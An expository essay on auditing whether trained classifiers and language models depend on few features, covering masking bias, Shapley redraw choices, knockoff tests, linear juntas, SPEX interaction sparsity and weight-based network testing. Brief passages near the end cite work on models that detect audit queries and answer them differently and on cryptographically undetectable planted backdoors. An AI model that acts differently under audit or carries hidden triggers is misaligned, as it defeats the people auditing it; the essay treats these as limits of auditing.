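Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the loss of accuracy comes from the filler itself. The image classifier ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.68% of intact photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. When they replaced a random 90% of each image with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of the network on images altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53% accuracy.

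The remaining tenth of each image therefore still held most of the information a classifier needs. The original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images. An auditor who tested it with 90% of patches masked would have learned little about how it classifies photographs. But the retrained networks compute different functions, so their accuracy does not show which pixels the original network uses.

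Hooker and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 16 features, of which only four carried a signal about the label. When they removed the other 12 first, a fitted linear model quickly lost accuracy, whereas a retrained model lost none until all 12 were gone. They treat the first result as misleading, but all 16 features shared a noise term, and a linear model can use the 12 without signal to cancel the noise in the other four. A junta tester should count those 12 features if the model gave them weight, even though a different model could do without them.

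In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways to remove words from text. They trained ten copies each of the language models BERT and RoBERTa to judge the sentiment of film reviews, and another ten of each to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens (words or parts of words). Each method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from what replaced them.

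The best results came from using BERT's own mask token or from stopping the model from attending to the removed tokens. For BERT on film reviews, replacing tokens with vectors of zeros gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than the mask token did. The method with the most natural-looking inputs used a language model to fill the gaps with plausible words and averaged the resulting predictions. It was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues treat low accuracy as a sign that inputs are far from the training data, but the low accuracy here may have another cause. If "terrible" is removed from a review, the language model might replace it with "wonderful", which gives the classifier false information.

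They also trained models on both the original texts and randomly masked copies with the same labels. This raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and almost removed the differences between fillers. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets.

For each text, they also searched for a small set of words that would preserve the model's confidence in its answer with every other word masked. On the sentence-pair task, a random search found sets that raised the confidence of ordinary models by 1.5 points on average. For models trained on masked texts, the best sets it found lowered confidence by 15.4 points. At least some of the ordinary models' apparent sparsity therefore came from how they respond to masks. The other data sets showed no large change of this kind. The search also tested the remaining words only when all were masked, whereas a k-junta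 must give the same answer for every setting of them.

Hase and colleagues use an extreme case to explain why such responses are hard to interpret. Suppose a model learns to classify the sentiment of single words. If an auditor masks the word, the input is only a mask, and the training data has no example of that input. The model's output then depends largely on factors such as its random initial weights.

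### A systematic bias

Altered inputs can also push a model's answers in one direction. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) calls this effect missingness bias. In its experiments, blacking out pixels skewed classifiers towards categories unrelated to the image. LIME, a popular method that explains an output by removing parts of the input and fitting a simple model to the results, then gave explanations indistinguishable from random ones. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, can skip the missing patches, which substantially reduced the bias.

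In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) studied the bias on eight medical data sets. They tested a vision transformer on scans and tissue images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on exam questions, and XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, on patient tables. They replaced image patches with black ones, words with a made-up string, and table entries with the column's average. The share of features they replaced ranged from zero to 90% or more.

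In one of their examples, the vision transformer correctly reported a tumour in a brain scan. When they masked irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible, it switched to "healthy". When it misclassified masked scans, it tended to answer "healthy", even if the masks avoided the central patches, where tumours are most likely.

To measure the bias, they compare how often the model gives each answer on masked and on intact inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a classifier reports a tumour in 50% of intact scans and 20% of masked ones, this is

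0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.19.

The score is only a rough guide. Masks that hide the tumour itself should change the answer, which raises the score even when there is no bias. If masks cause equal numbers of errors in both directions, the score is zero despite those errors.

Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias by adjusting the model's output scores with a linear formula, which they fit so that answers on masked inputs match those on intact ones. This worked on images, text and tables, often better than retraining the model. XGBoost's built-in support for missing values was less reliable, and appeared to make the bias worse on two of the three tables.

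Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction formula for each share of masked features, so masking one more word can change which formula applies. In a junta test, the corrected function might therefore depend on every word even if the original model depends on only a few. The correction also requires the model's output scores, which some providers do not release.

Another option is to be stricter about which changes of output count. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) points out that the usual measures count a change to any other category, even if it occurs only because the image looks strange. Its own measure counts only a change to one plausible category. An auditor could define the output bit similarly for a classifier with many categories, but this would not help with the tumour detector, which has only two answers.

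### Correlated features

With tabular data, an auditor often keeps some of an applicant's values and takes the rest from another applicant chosen at random. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue against this in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, because the combined record is realistic only if the features are independent.

Their evidence concerns Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the features. The auditor reveals a record's values one at a time, in random order, and tracks the model's output averaged over possible values of the features still hidden. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in this averaged output when the auditor reveals that feature. The result depends on how the auditor fills in the hidden features. An unconditional redraw takes their values from a random record, regardless of the known values, while a conditional redraw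 takes them from their distribution among records that share the known values.

In one experiment, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 records with 20 numerical features. In 99% of the records, all the features were noisy readings of a single hidden bit. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features showed the opposite bit. They trained a detector that identified every outlier. An outlier's first five features don't fit the rest, so those five should have the largest Shapley values. With unconditional redraws, between a quarter and two-thirds of the explanations got this wrong, depending on the amount of noise, because splicing two ordinary records with different hidden bits creates a new outlier. Conditional redraws led to far fewer errors.

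In another experiment, they trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained a second version with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions gave the same prediction for 98.5% of people. With unconditional redraws, the Shapley value of sex was zero for the second version, while conditional redraws gave similar explanations for both. An auditor who relied on unconditional redraws could conclude that the second network's predictions were unrelated to sex, although they nearly always matched the first's. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) warn in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a model may even detect artificial queries and answer them differently from real inputs.

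### The case for breaking correlations

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take the opposite view. In their main example, a model outputs x1, and the data contains a second feature, x2, that always equals x1. Both are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so when both are 1, the output is 1/2 above its average. Conditional redraws credit x1 and x2 with 1/4 each, because either value reveals the output, even though the model never uses x2. Unconditional redraws credit x1 with the full 1/2 and x2 with nothing.

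Janzing and colleagues argue that inside the computer the inputs cause the output, however income and postcode are related in the world. To learn what an input does, they say, an auditor should set it and let the others vary as they normally do, as in an experiment. If setting x1 also changed x2, the auditor would not know which of them changed the output.

They tested this on linear models, where a feature's true contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. They used simulated data with 3 and 10 features, and measurements from smartphone sensors. In 1,000 runs for each case, unconditional redraws came closer to the true contributions. This is weak evidence. In a linear model, the Shapley values from unconditional redraws equal those contributions apart from sampling error, so the comparison favours unconditional redraws. Linear models also behave predictably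 on strange inputs, which Frye and colleagues say neural networks fail to do.

Unconditional redraws measure how the model's output responds when someone changes its inputs, while conditional redraws measure how much can be learned about the output from a feature's value, including indirectly through other features. An experiment by Frye and colleagues supports this reading. They trained a model to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs, then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers. The Shapley values from conditional redraws agreed with the average gain in accuracy from adding an answer to the subset used for training.

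The definition of a k-junta fits the view of Janzing and colleagues. A model that outputs x1 depends on x1 alone, even if x1 and x2 are always equal in real data. An auditor can confirm this only by submitting inputs where the two differ, because a model that outputs x2 would look identical on real data. Distance measured on real inputs is closer to what Frye and colleagues want to measure, since a rule that outputs x2 matches the model on every real input. An auditor who wants a short rule for predicting decisions about current applicants can use either feature. But if x1 and x2 might later differ, for instance because applicants learn to change one of them, the auditor needs to know which one the model uses.

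### Redrawing features to fit the rest

If an auditor could redraw features exactly from their conditional distribution, they could measure near-sparsity on real data much as on uniform inputs. For a set S of features, the auditor takes a real input, keeps the values in S, redraws the others conditional on those values, and compares the model's outputs on the original and redrawn inputs. The average disagreement is again between one and two times the model's distance from the best rule that uses only S, with distance now measured on real inputs.

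In the running example, suppose features 2 to 5 are always equal and S contains x1 and x2. A conditional redraw always gives features 3 to 5 the value of x2, so the output never changes and the disagreement is zero, as it should be. The simple distribution-free tester, however, rejects this model for k = 2.

This doesn't contradict the lower bound on samples for models that are sparse only on real inputs, because that bound applies to a tester that knows the distribution only through samples, whereas a perfect conditional redraw requires detailed knowledge of it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, when discussing methods that remove image patches, that conditional redraws avoid unrealistic inputs but need a model of the data's conditional distribution. If the data model gives every outcome a probability within δ of the true one, the measured disagreement is off by at most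 δ. To confirm a disagreement below 0.01, the auditor therefore needs a data model with an error below 0.01 for the relevant features, which is hard to check when there are hundreds of them.

Conditional redraws are also hard to combine with binary search, because the hybrid inputs it queries may be impossible records. An auditor who wants only realistic queries has to start with a candidate set or test features separately.

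### Tests that limit false discoveries

Statisticians have used conditional redraws to test features, mostly to learn about the world rather than about a model. *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced model-X knockoffs and applied them to a study of Crohn's disease. The method tests whether a feature, such as a genetic variant, provides information about the outcome that the other features don't.

For each feature, it generates an artificial copy, the knockoff, which relates to the other features just as the original does but is made without using the outcome. An importance score then compares each original with its copy. If a feature carries no extra information, its copy is as likely to come out ahead as the original. The number of copies that win by a clear margin therefore indicates how many useless originals win by the same margin. The method looks for the smallest margin at which

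(1 + number of copies that win) / (number of originals that win) ≤ α

and reports the originals that win by at least this margin.

This keeps the false discovery rate, the average share of reported features that are false discoveries, at or below α. With α = 0.2, the method could report 15 features if two copies also won by the same margin, since (1 + 2)/15 = 0.2. Even if no copy wins, the ratio is 1 divided by the number of reported features, so the method can never report just one to four features at this setting. This is a drawback if the auditor expects a very sparse answer.

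*The Holdout Randomization Test* (Tansey, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that gives a p-value for each feature and works with any predictive model. The test measures the model's error on records the model has not seen, then redraws one feature many times, conditionally on the others, and measures the error each time. If the error is lower with the real values than with almost all the redrawn ones, the feature carries information that the model uses to predict better. The test can miss a feature that affects the output without improving the predictions.

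Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, turned these ideas into tests of the model itself. They explain that replacing the true outcome with the model's output is not enough, because a neural network's output usually changes slightly with every input, so given enough data a test for any effect at all would report nearly every feature. Exact junta testers have the same weakness. Burns and colleagues instead test whether the output for a particular input is more extreme than one would expect after redrawing a feature, or a group of features, conditionally on the rest.

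Their first test redraws each feature K times. If t is the score for the real input, the p-value is

(1 + number of redraws with a score of at least t) / (K + 1).

A standard correction for multiple tests then limits the false discovery rate, provided that the tests are independent or depend on one another in certain ways. With 100 features, α = 0.2 and K = 100 redraws of each feature, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so the test can report either no features or at least five. Reporting just one requires about 500 redraws of each feature, or about 50,000 queries to explain one output.

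Burns and colleagues' second test redraws each feature only once or twice and applies the knockoff rule to the differences. Its false discovery rate is provably at most α when the differences are independent. If they are not, the limit for a collection of independent inputs is α times the largest number of features tested in any one input. They applied the test to 1,000 film reviews of about 96 words each, with α = 0.15. The second limit is then above 14, which guarantees nothing because the rate cannot exceed 1. In their simulations, however, the false discovery rate was below the target of 0.2 in all but one case, where it was 0.212.

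All these guarantees assume that the redraws follow the right conditional distribution. *Panning for Gold* includes only preliminary simulations of what happens when they do not. Burns and colleagues show one such failure. An image classifier labeled a picture as an airship with 97% confidence, and they used another network to paint over parts of the picture. Covering the airship reduced the confidence to 5%, as expected. Covering a piece of empty sky also reduced it, to 81%, and the test reported the sky as important. This false discovery came from the data model, which had painted an unrealistic patch of sky.

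Duplicated information causes the opposite problem. In the running example with features 2 to 5 always equal, redrawing any one of these four conditional on the other features never changes its value. A test that redraws one feature at a time would therefore report only x1, although x1 alone predicts the output no better than chance. The auditor would have to redraw features 2 to 5 together to discover that they matter.

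These tests limit how many reported features are false, while a junta tester that accepts must limit how much the remaining features matter, so a short list of discoveries is not evidence of sparsity. In one simulation by Burns and colleagues, the model had 100 correlated features, and its output jumped when both features in certain pairs were large. The first test made no false discoveries but found essentially none of the features that mattered.

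## What would a verdict say about a trained model?

A k-junta uses the same k features for every input. Another model might use only a few features for each decision, but different ones for different inputs. A junta tester may reject that model, even though each of its decisions has a short explanation.

### Few features per input, many overall

The address function shows how large the difference can be. Its input is three address bits and eight data bits. The address bits, read as a binary number, select one of the data bits, and the function outputs that bit. A lender's model would work this way if the lender offered eight types of loan and the model used a different entry on the form to decide applications for each type.

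On any input, four features determine the output: the three address bits and the data bit they select. But all 11 features are relevant, and no rule that uses a fixed set of four features predicts the output well. A rule that uses the three address bits and one data bit is always right when the address selects that bit. On the other 7/8 of inputs it is right only half the time, so it is wrong on 7/16 of all inputs.

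Leaving out an address bit helps a little. Two address bits narrow the choice to a pair of data bits. Suppose the rule also uses one data bit from each of two pairs. When the address points to one of these pairs, the rule outputs the data bit it has and errs 1/4 of the time, and for the other two pairs it errs half the time. Its average error rate is 3/8, and no other choice of four features does better.

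| k | Distance from the address function to the nearest k-junta |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.438 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.313 |
| 6 or 7 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 0.188 |
| 9 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.063 |
| 11 | 0 |

Larger versions are more extreme. With 10 address bits and 1,024 data bits, 11 features determine the output for any given input. A rule that errs on at most 10% of inputs needs 820 of the data bits and all 10 address bits, because leaving out even one address bit makes the rule wrong on at least 25% of inputs.

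Complexity theorists call a set of features a certificate for an input if their values determine the output regardless of the other features. Every input to a k-junta has a certificate of at most k features, but the address function shows that a function with small certificates need not be a junta. If a decision tree checks at most d features on any path, every input has a certificate of at most d features, but the whole tree can use up to 2^d − 1 different features. An auditor who wants each decision to have a short explanation could therefore test for a small decision tree instead of a junta. A tree with 16 leaves can compute the address function, so the testers that Diakonikolas's group and Bshouty designed for small trees would accept it with the size limit set to 16 leaves.

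An auditor who flips one feature at a time can miss part of an input's certificate. In the address function, flipping the selected data bit always changes the output, but flipping an address bit changes it only if the newly selected data bit has a different value, which happens half the time. On average, this method finds two and a half of the certificate's four features. Checking a proposed certificate is easier than finding one, because the auditor can hold its features fixed and redraw the others. If 300 redraws never change the output, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of redraws would change it.

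Explanation researchers often look for a set of features that preserves the model's answer when a filler replaces all the others, which is a weaker requirement than dependence on only a few features. In 2021, Carter and co-authors reported that image classifiers can remain confident when most of an image's pixels are hidden. Each such result covers one image and one filler, so it is not evidence that the classifier is close to a junta.

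### Few directions instead of few features

Many models combine their features before producing an output. Suppose a credit model adds up 100 entries, each scaled to have an average of zero, and approves the application if the total is positive. If the entries are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the best rule on k of them checks whether their partial sum is positive. This rule differs from the model on 40% of inputs for k = 10 and on 25% for k = 50, and k must exceed 90 to bring the error below 10%. The model is therefore dense by the standards of junta testing, even though every decision depends only on the total.

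De, Mossel and Neeman (2018), in *Is your function low-dimensional?*, call a function a linear k-junta if it has the form

f(x) = g(u1 · x, ..., uk · x),

where each u · x is a weighted sum of the features. An ordinary k-junta is the special case in which each sum contains a single feature. A neural network whose first layer has k units is also a linear k-junta, because the input can affect the output only through k weighted sums.

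The features here are real numbers, and distance is the probability of disagreement when each feature is an independent draw from the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. This distribution is the same in every direction, so the definition does not depend on the choice of axes. That suits methods such as principal component analysis, which start with no natural choice of axes.

No tester with a limited number of queries can recognize every linear k-junta, even with two features and k = 1. For example, a function might divide the plane into very thin parallel stripes and give a random answer on each. It depends on only one direction, but a tester can discover this only by querying two distant points in the same stripe. If the stripes are thin enough, the tester will almost certainly miss such a pair, and the answers will look random.

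De and colleagues therefore add a limit s on the function's surface area, the size of the boundary between the "yes" and "no" regions, weighted towards places where inputs are common. A single straight boundary through the centre has a surface area of about 0.4, while random stripes of width 0.001 have about 500. The tester accepts linear k-juntas with surface area at most s and rejects functions that are ε-far from every linear k-junta with surface area at most s(1 + ε). It makes poly(k · s/ε) queries, regardless of n, and is non-adaptive, meaning it sends them all in one batch. Any non-adaptive tester needs at least s^(1/10) queries, so some growth with s is unavoidable.

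The method uses gradients, which give the direction in which a function's value rises fastest at each point. The model's output jumps between two values, so the tester first smooths it by averaging over nearby inputs. If the model depends on only k directions, every gradient of the smoothed function is a combination of those directions. If the model is far from every function that depends on only k directions, sampling gradients at random points will soon produce at least k + 1 substantially different directions.

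Computing one gradient would take a number of queries that grows with n, so the tester estimates only the inner products between gradients, which are single numbers. For k = 1, suppose two gradients have inner products of 25 and 100 with themselves and 50 with each other. Since 25 · 100 − 50² = 0, they are parallel, as they must be if the model depends on only one direction. If the 50 were 0 instead, they would be perpendicular and the model would depend on at least two directions. For larger k, the tester puts the inner products of many gradients in a matrix and checks whether more than k of its eigenvalues are clearly above zero.

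A trained model will hardly ever depend on exactly k directions. De, Mossel and Neeman (2020) make this criticism of their earlier work in *Robust testing of low-dimensional functions*, and give a tolerant tester that uses k^poly(s/ε) queries, where s is the function's surface area and ε is the gap between the thresholds. For fixed s and ε, this is polynomial in k, whereas the best known tolerant tester for bits needs 2^Õ(k^(1/3)) queries. This advantage can disappear for functions of bits, because they can have a large surface area when rewritten for real inputs. If each bit is the sign of a real number, the XOR of k bits has a surface area of about 0.4k, and the bound becomes k^poly(k).

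The auditor also learns less from an acceptance here than from one for an ordinary junta. A single direction can have a different weight for each of a thousand features, and the tester does not reveal those weights. It cannot do so with a number of queries independent of n, because writing the weights down takes more than n bits. The tester is also limited by its assumption of Gaussian inputs, and De and colleagues (2018) see no reason to believe that a distribution-free tester for linear juntas is even possible.

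### Sparse interactions in language models

Researchers have measured a related kind of sparsity in trained language models. They mask random parts of one text, record how the output changes, and write the result as a sum of Fourier terms, called interactions, one for each set of words. If a few interactions account for most of the variation, the model is sparse in this sense on that text.

*SPEX*, by Kang, Butler and colleagues, searches for the large coefficients without checking every set. It chooses maskings that sort the coefficients into 256 groups, then computes each group's sum from the outputs. If large coefficients are rare, most groups contain at most one. To find the set of words that a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the queries with certain words switched between masked and unmasked. This reverses a coefficient's sign exactly when its set contains an odd number of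 the switched words, so the pattern of signs identifies the set. An error-correcting code keeps the number of repetitions to about 5 log n. SPEX does this with three different groupings and can submit every masking in one batch.

The team tested the method on two tasks. DistilBERT, a small model, judged the sentiment of film reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered questions about written passages from two datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. For the reviews, the measured output was the model's score for "positive". For the questions, it was how likely the model was to still give its original answer. The table compares SPEX with LIME, which in these tests scores each word separately. R² is the share of the output's variation over random maskings that each explanation predicts.

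| Task and unit masked | Units per text | Average coefficients kept | R², SPEX | R², LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 16–31 | 209 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Film reviews, words | 128–255 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews, words | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP, words | 512–1,023 | 36 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

These runs used about 16,000 to 43,000 queries per text, depending on its length. For the shortest reviews, of 8 to 15 words, R² rounds to 1.00, but this is weak evidence of sparsity because the query budget exceeds the number of possible maskings for texts of up to 14 words. On film reviews, the number of coefficients and the fit both fall as the texts get longer. The drop in coefficients may therefore reflect interactions that SPEX missed in long reviews rather than a sparser model.

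*ProxySPEX*, by largely the same team, needs about a tenth as many queries for an equally good fit, but ran only three to five times faster. It fits a collection of small decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and reads the interactions off the trees. This works because when a set of words interacts strongly, its subsets tend to as well. When a set was among the strongest interactions, usually more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one word were too. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the fit of the full collection of trees on film reviews of 256 to 512 words and on captioned images.

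The trees can fail when a large interaction occurs without smaller interactions among the same features. If the output is the XOR of five words' mask bits, the only interaction involves all five words and no single split improves the prediction, so a greedy tree has no basis for choosing its first split. *ProxySPEX* confirmed this weakness in simulations with ten random interactions of five features each.

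The analyst also partly decides how many interactions remain. According to *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), ProxySPEX keeps just enough coefficients to cover 95% of the fitted trees' total Fourier weight. The paper's own method, ProxySHAP, skips this step and calculates the scores directly from the trees. As the ProxySPEX cutoff approaches 100%, its results approach those of ProxySHAP, but ProxySPEX requires much more computation.

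Two other papers report similar sparsity. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) pools the interactions from 20 random texts for each combination of model and data set and finds that the vast majority are close to zero. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions almost reproduce a language model's output on every possible masking of a text.

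### Few interactions can still involve many features

The address function depends on all 11 of its features, but only 64 of its 2,048 Fourier coefficients are nonzero, so about 3% of its interactions reproduce it perfectly. A plain average of 100 features depends equally on every feature, yet it has at most 101 nonzero coefficients out of 2^100, a share of less than 10^-28. Percentages like these mostly reflect how many sets of features exist, so they give little information about how many features the model uses.

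The number of coefficients is more informative. SPEX keeps about 82 for the longest reviews, and its settings assume that an interaction rarely involves more than five words, so the explanation uses at most about 410 words. That is well below the 1,024 to 2,047 words in these reviews, but it is still far too many for a short explanation, and it leaves 29% of the variation unexplained.

Depending on only a few features also doesn't imply having only a few nonzero coefficients. A model that follows an arbitrary lookup table on ten features is a 10-junta, but it typically has around a thousand nonzero coefficients. A junta tester with k = 10 would accept this model, but a method that looks for a few large interactions would do badly on it.

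R² does not translate directly into distance either. Suppose the output is +1 or −1, and each value occurs equally often. An explanation with an R² of 0.71 then has a mean squared error of 0.29. Wherever the explanation has the wrong sign, its squared error is at least 1, so the sign is wrong on at most 29% of maskings. This argument does not apply to the film-review experiments, which measure a continuous score. A good fit to the score can still give many wrong verdicts if the score is often near the point where the verdict changes.

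Each of these results also describes only one text. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. As with the address function, a model can need only three sentences for each answer and still depend on every position in its input, because the sentences it needs can be in different places in different texts.

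### What a junta test would cost

An auditor could run a junta test on the same kind of maskings with fewer queries, because the test does not estimate how much each word contributes. For a text of 100 words, k = 10 and ε = 0.05, the search without blocks needs 660 rounds, or 1,320 queries, to keep the risk of error below 1/3. Eleven binary searches add about 77 more. SPEX uses 31,488 maskings for a text of this length.

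Exact testers need fewer queries, but their verdict would probably be a rejection that isn't very useful, because they count even rare effects and the SPEX results suggest that many words have some effect on the score.

A more informative trial would combine the two approaches. The auditor could use ProxySPEX to propose ten words, then draw 1,000 new pairs of maskings that agree on those words and differ at random elsewhere, which requires 2,000 queries. If the model's verdict differs in 8% of pairs, the distance to the best rule on those ten words is between about 4% and 8%, apart from sampling error, so that rule predicts the verdict on roughly 92% to 96% of maskings of this one text. The pairs must be new because words chosen for their performance on the old maskings will predict the verdict better on those maskings than on others.

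### Dependence that random queries miss

Suppose a credit model follows a rule on five features, except that one more feature affects the decision when 30 other bits match a particular pattern. On uniform inputs, the pattern occurs with probability 2^-30, or about one in a billion, so a million random queries have about a 0.1% chance of including it.

This model depends on 36 features, but it is within about 10^-9 of a 5-junta. A tolerant tester with k = 5 must accept it for any practical thresholds, and an exact tester will almost certainly accept it too. But distance does not reflect how much the model's departures from the junta matter, and an applicant who knows the pattern can submit it every time. Measures of fit have the same limitation, since an R² close to 1 on 10,000 random maskings would not rule out such an exception.

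How rare the pattern is also depends on the inputs. If it requires 30 features to be on, and each is independently on for 90% of real applicants, it occurs in about 4% of applications, so a tester that draws from real records would find it quickly. Once the auditor has one matching input, they can set the extra feature so that it changes the decision, then flip each of the other features in turn. Flipping any feature in the pattern restores the ordinary decision, which makes those features easy to identify.

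An exception added on purpose can be much harder to find than this one. Goldwasser and co-authors showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect from queries alone.

### What access to the weights adds

An auditor who can read a model's weights can prove that a feature is irrelevant, which queries cannot do unless they cover every input. If every weight leading out of an input feature is zero, the feature cannot affect the output on any input. In a network with 1,000 features and 1,000 units in the first layer, an auditor can check every feature by reading a million numbers. If the first layer's weight matrix has rank k, the network is a linear junta that depends on at most k directions. Because the effects of nonzero weights can cancel, a nonzero weight does not prove that a feature is relevant,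 and a high rank does not prove that the network depends on many directions. An auditor can prove that a feature is relevant with two queries that differ only in that feature and return different outputs.

*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) studies how much a tester can learn from a small sample of a network's weights. The basic network has n input bits, one hidden layer of m ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and a single output bit. A network is (ε, δ)-far from a property if changing at most an ε fraction of the weights in each layer cannot bring its function within distance δ of one that has the property.

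Their main example is the property of always outputting 0. Deciding this exactly is NP-hard, which means that no fast algorithm is likely to exist. Their tester samples some inputs and hidden units, adjusts the output threshold to allow for sampling error, and checks whether the small network that connects them ever outputs 1. If λ is the allowed probability of error, it reads

O(ln²(1/(ελ)) / ε^6)

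weights, however large the network is. For ε = 0.1 and λ = 1/3, that is about 12 million before constants, so the saving matters only for very large networks.

For some networks, sampling the weights is far better than querying. Czumaj and Sohler construct networks that output 1 so rarely that a tester submitting random inputs would need exponentially many to find one that produces it. Their tester recognises these networks from a sample of the weights. They also found that a tester must read at least on the order of m weights if it may reject only after finding an input on which the network outputs 1. If an unknown input distribution replaces the uniform one, they found that the number of queries must grow almost in proportion to n, even for this simple property.

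The kind of exception described above also makes little difference under their definition of distance. In an ordinary network with bias terms, one hidden unit can detect a 30-bit pattern, and an auditor could disable that unit by setting a single output weight to zero. With 1,000 hidden units, that changes 0.1% of the output layer's weights, so by this kind of measure the network is very close to one without the exception. Czumaj and Sohler even prove that every network of their basic type is close, in their sense, to one that computes either the constant 0 or the OR of its inputs. We can therefore infer little about what a particular trained network does from its closeness in this sense.

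They do not give a tester for juntas. They list juntas among the problems that "might be in reach", and warn that testing for them only looks equivalent to testing for the constant 0. An auditor who has the weights can still use them to choose better queries. In one experiment in *ProxySPEX*, the bits were 96 attention heads inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each of which could be switched off, and the output was the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. Measuring 5,000 random combinations took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. A junta test with the same set-up would check whether a few heads determine if the accuracy stays above a chosen level, so its verdict would be about the model's internal parts rather than its inputs.
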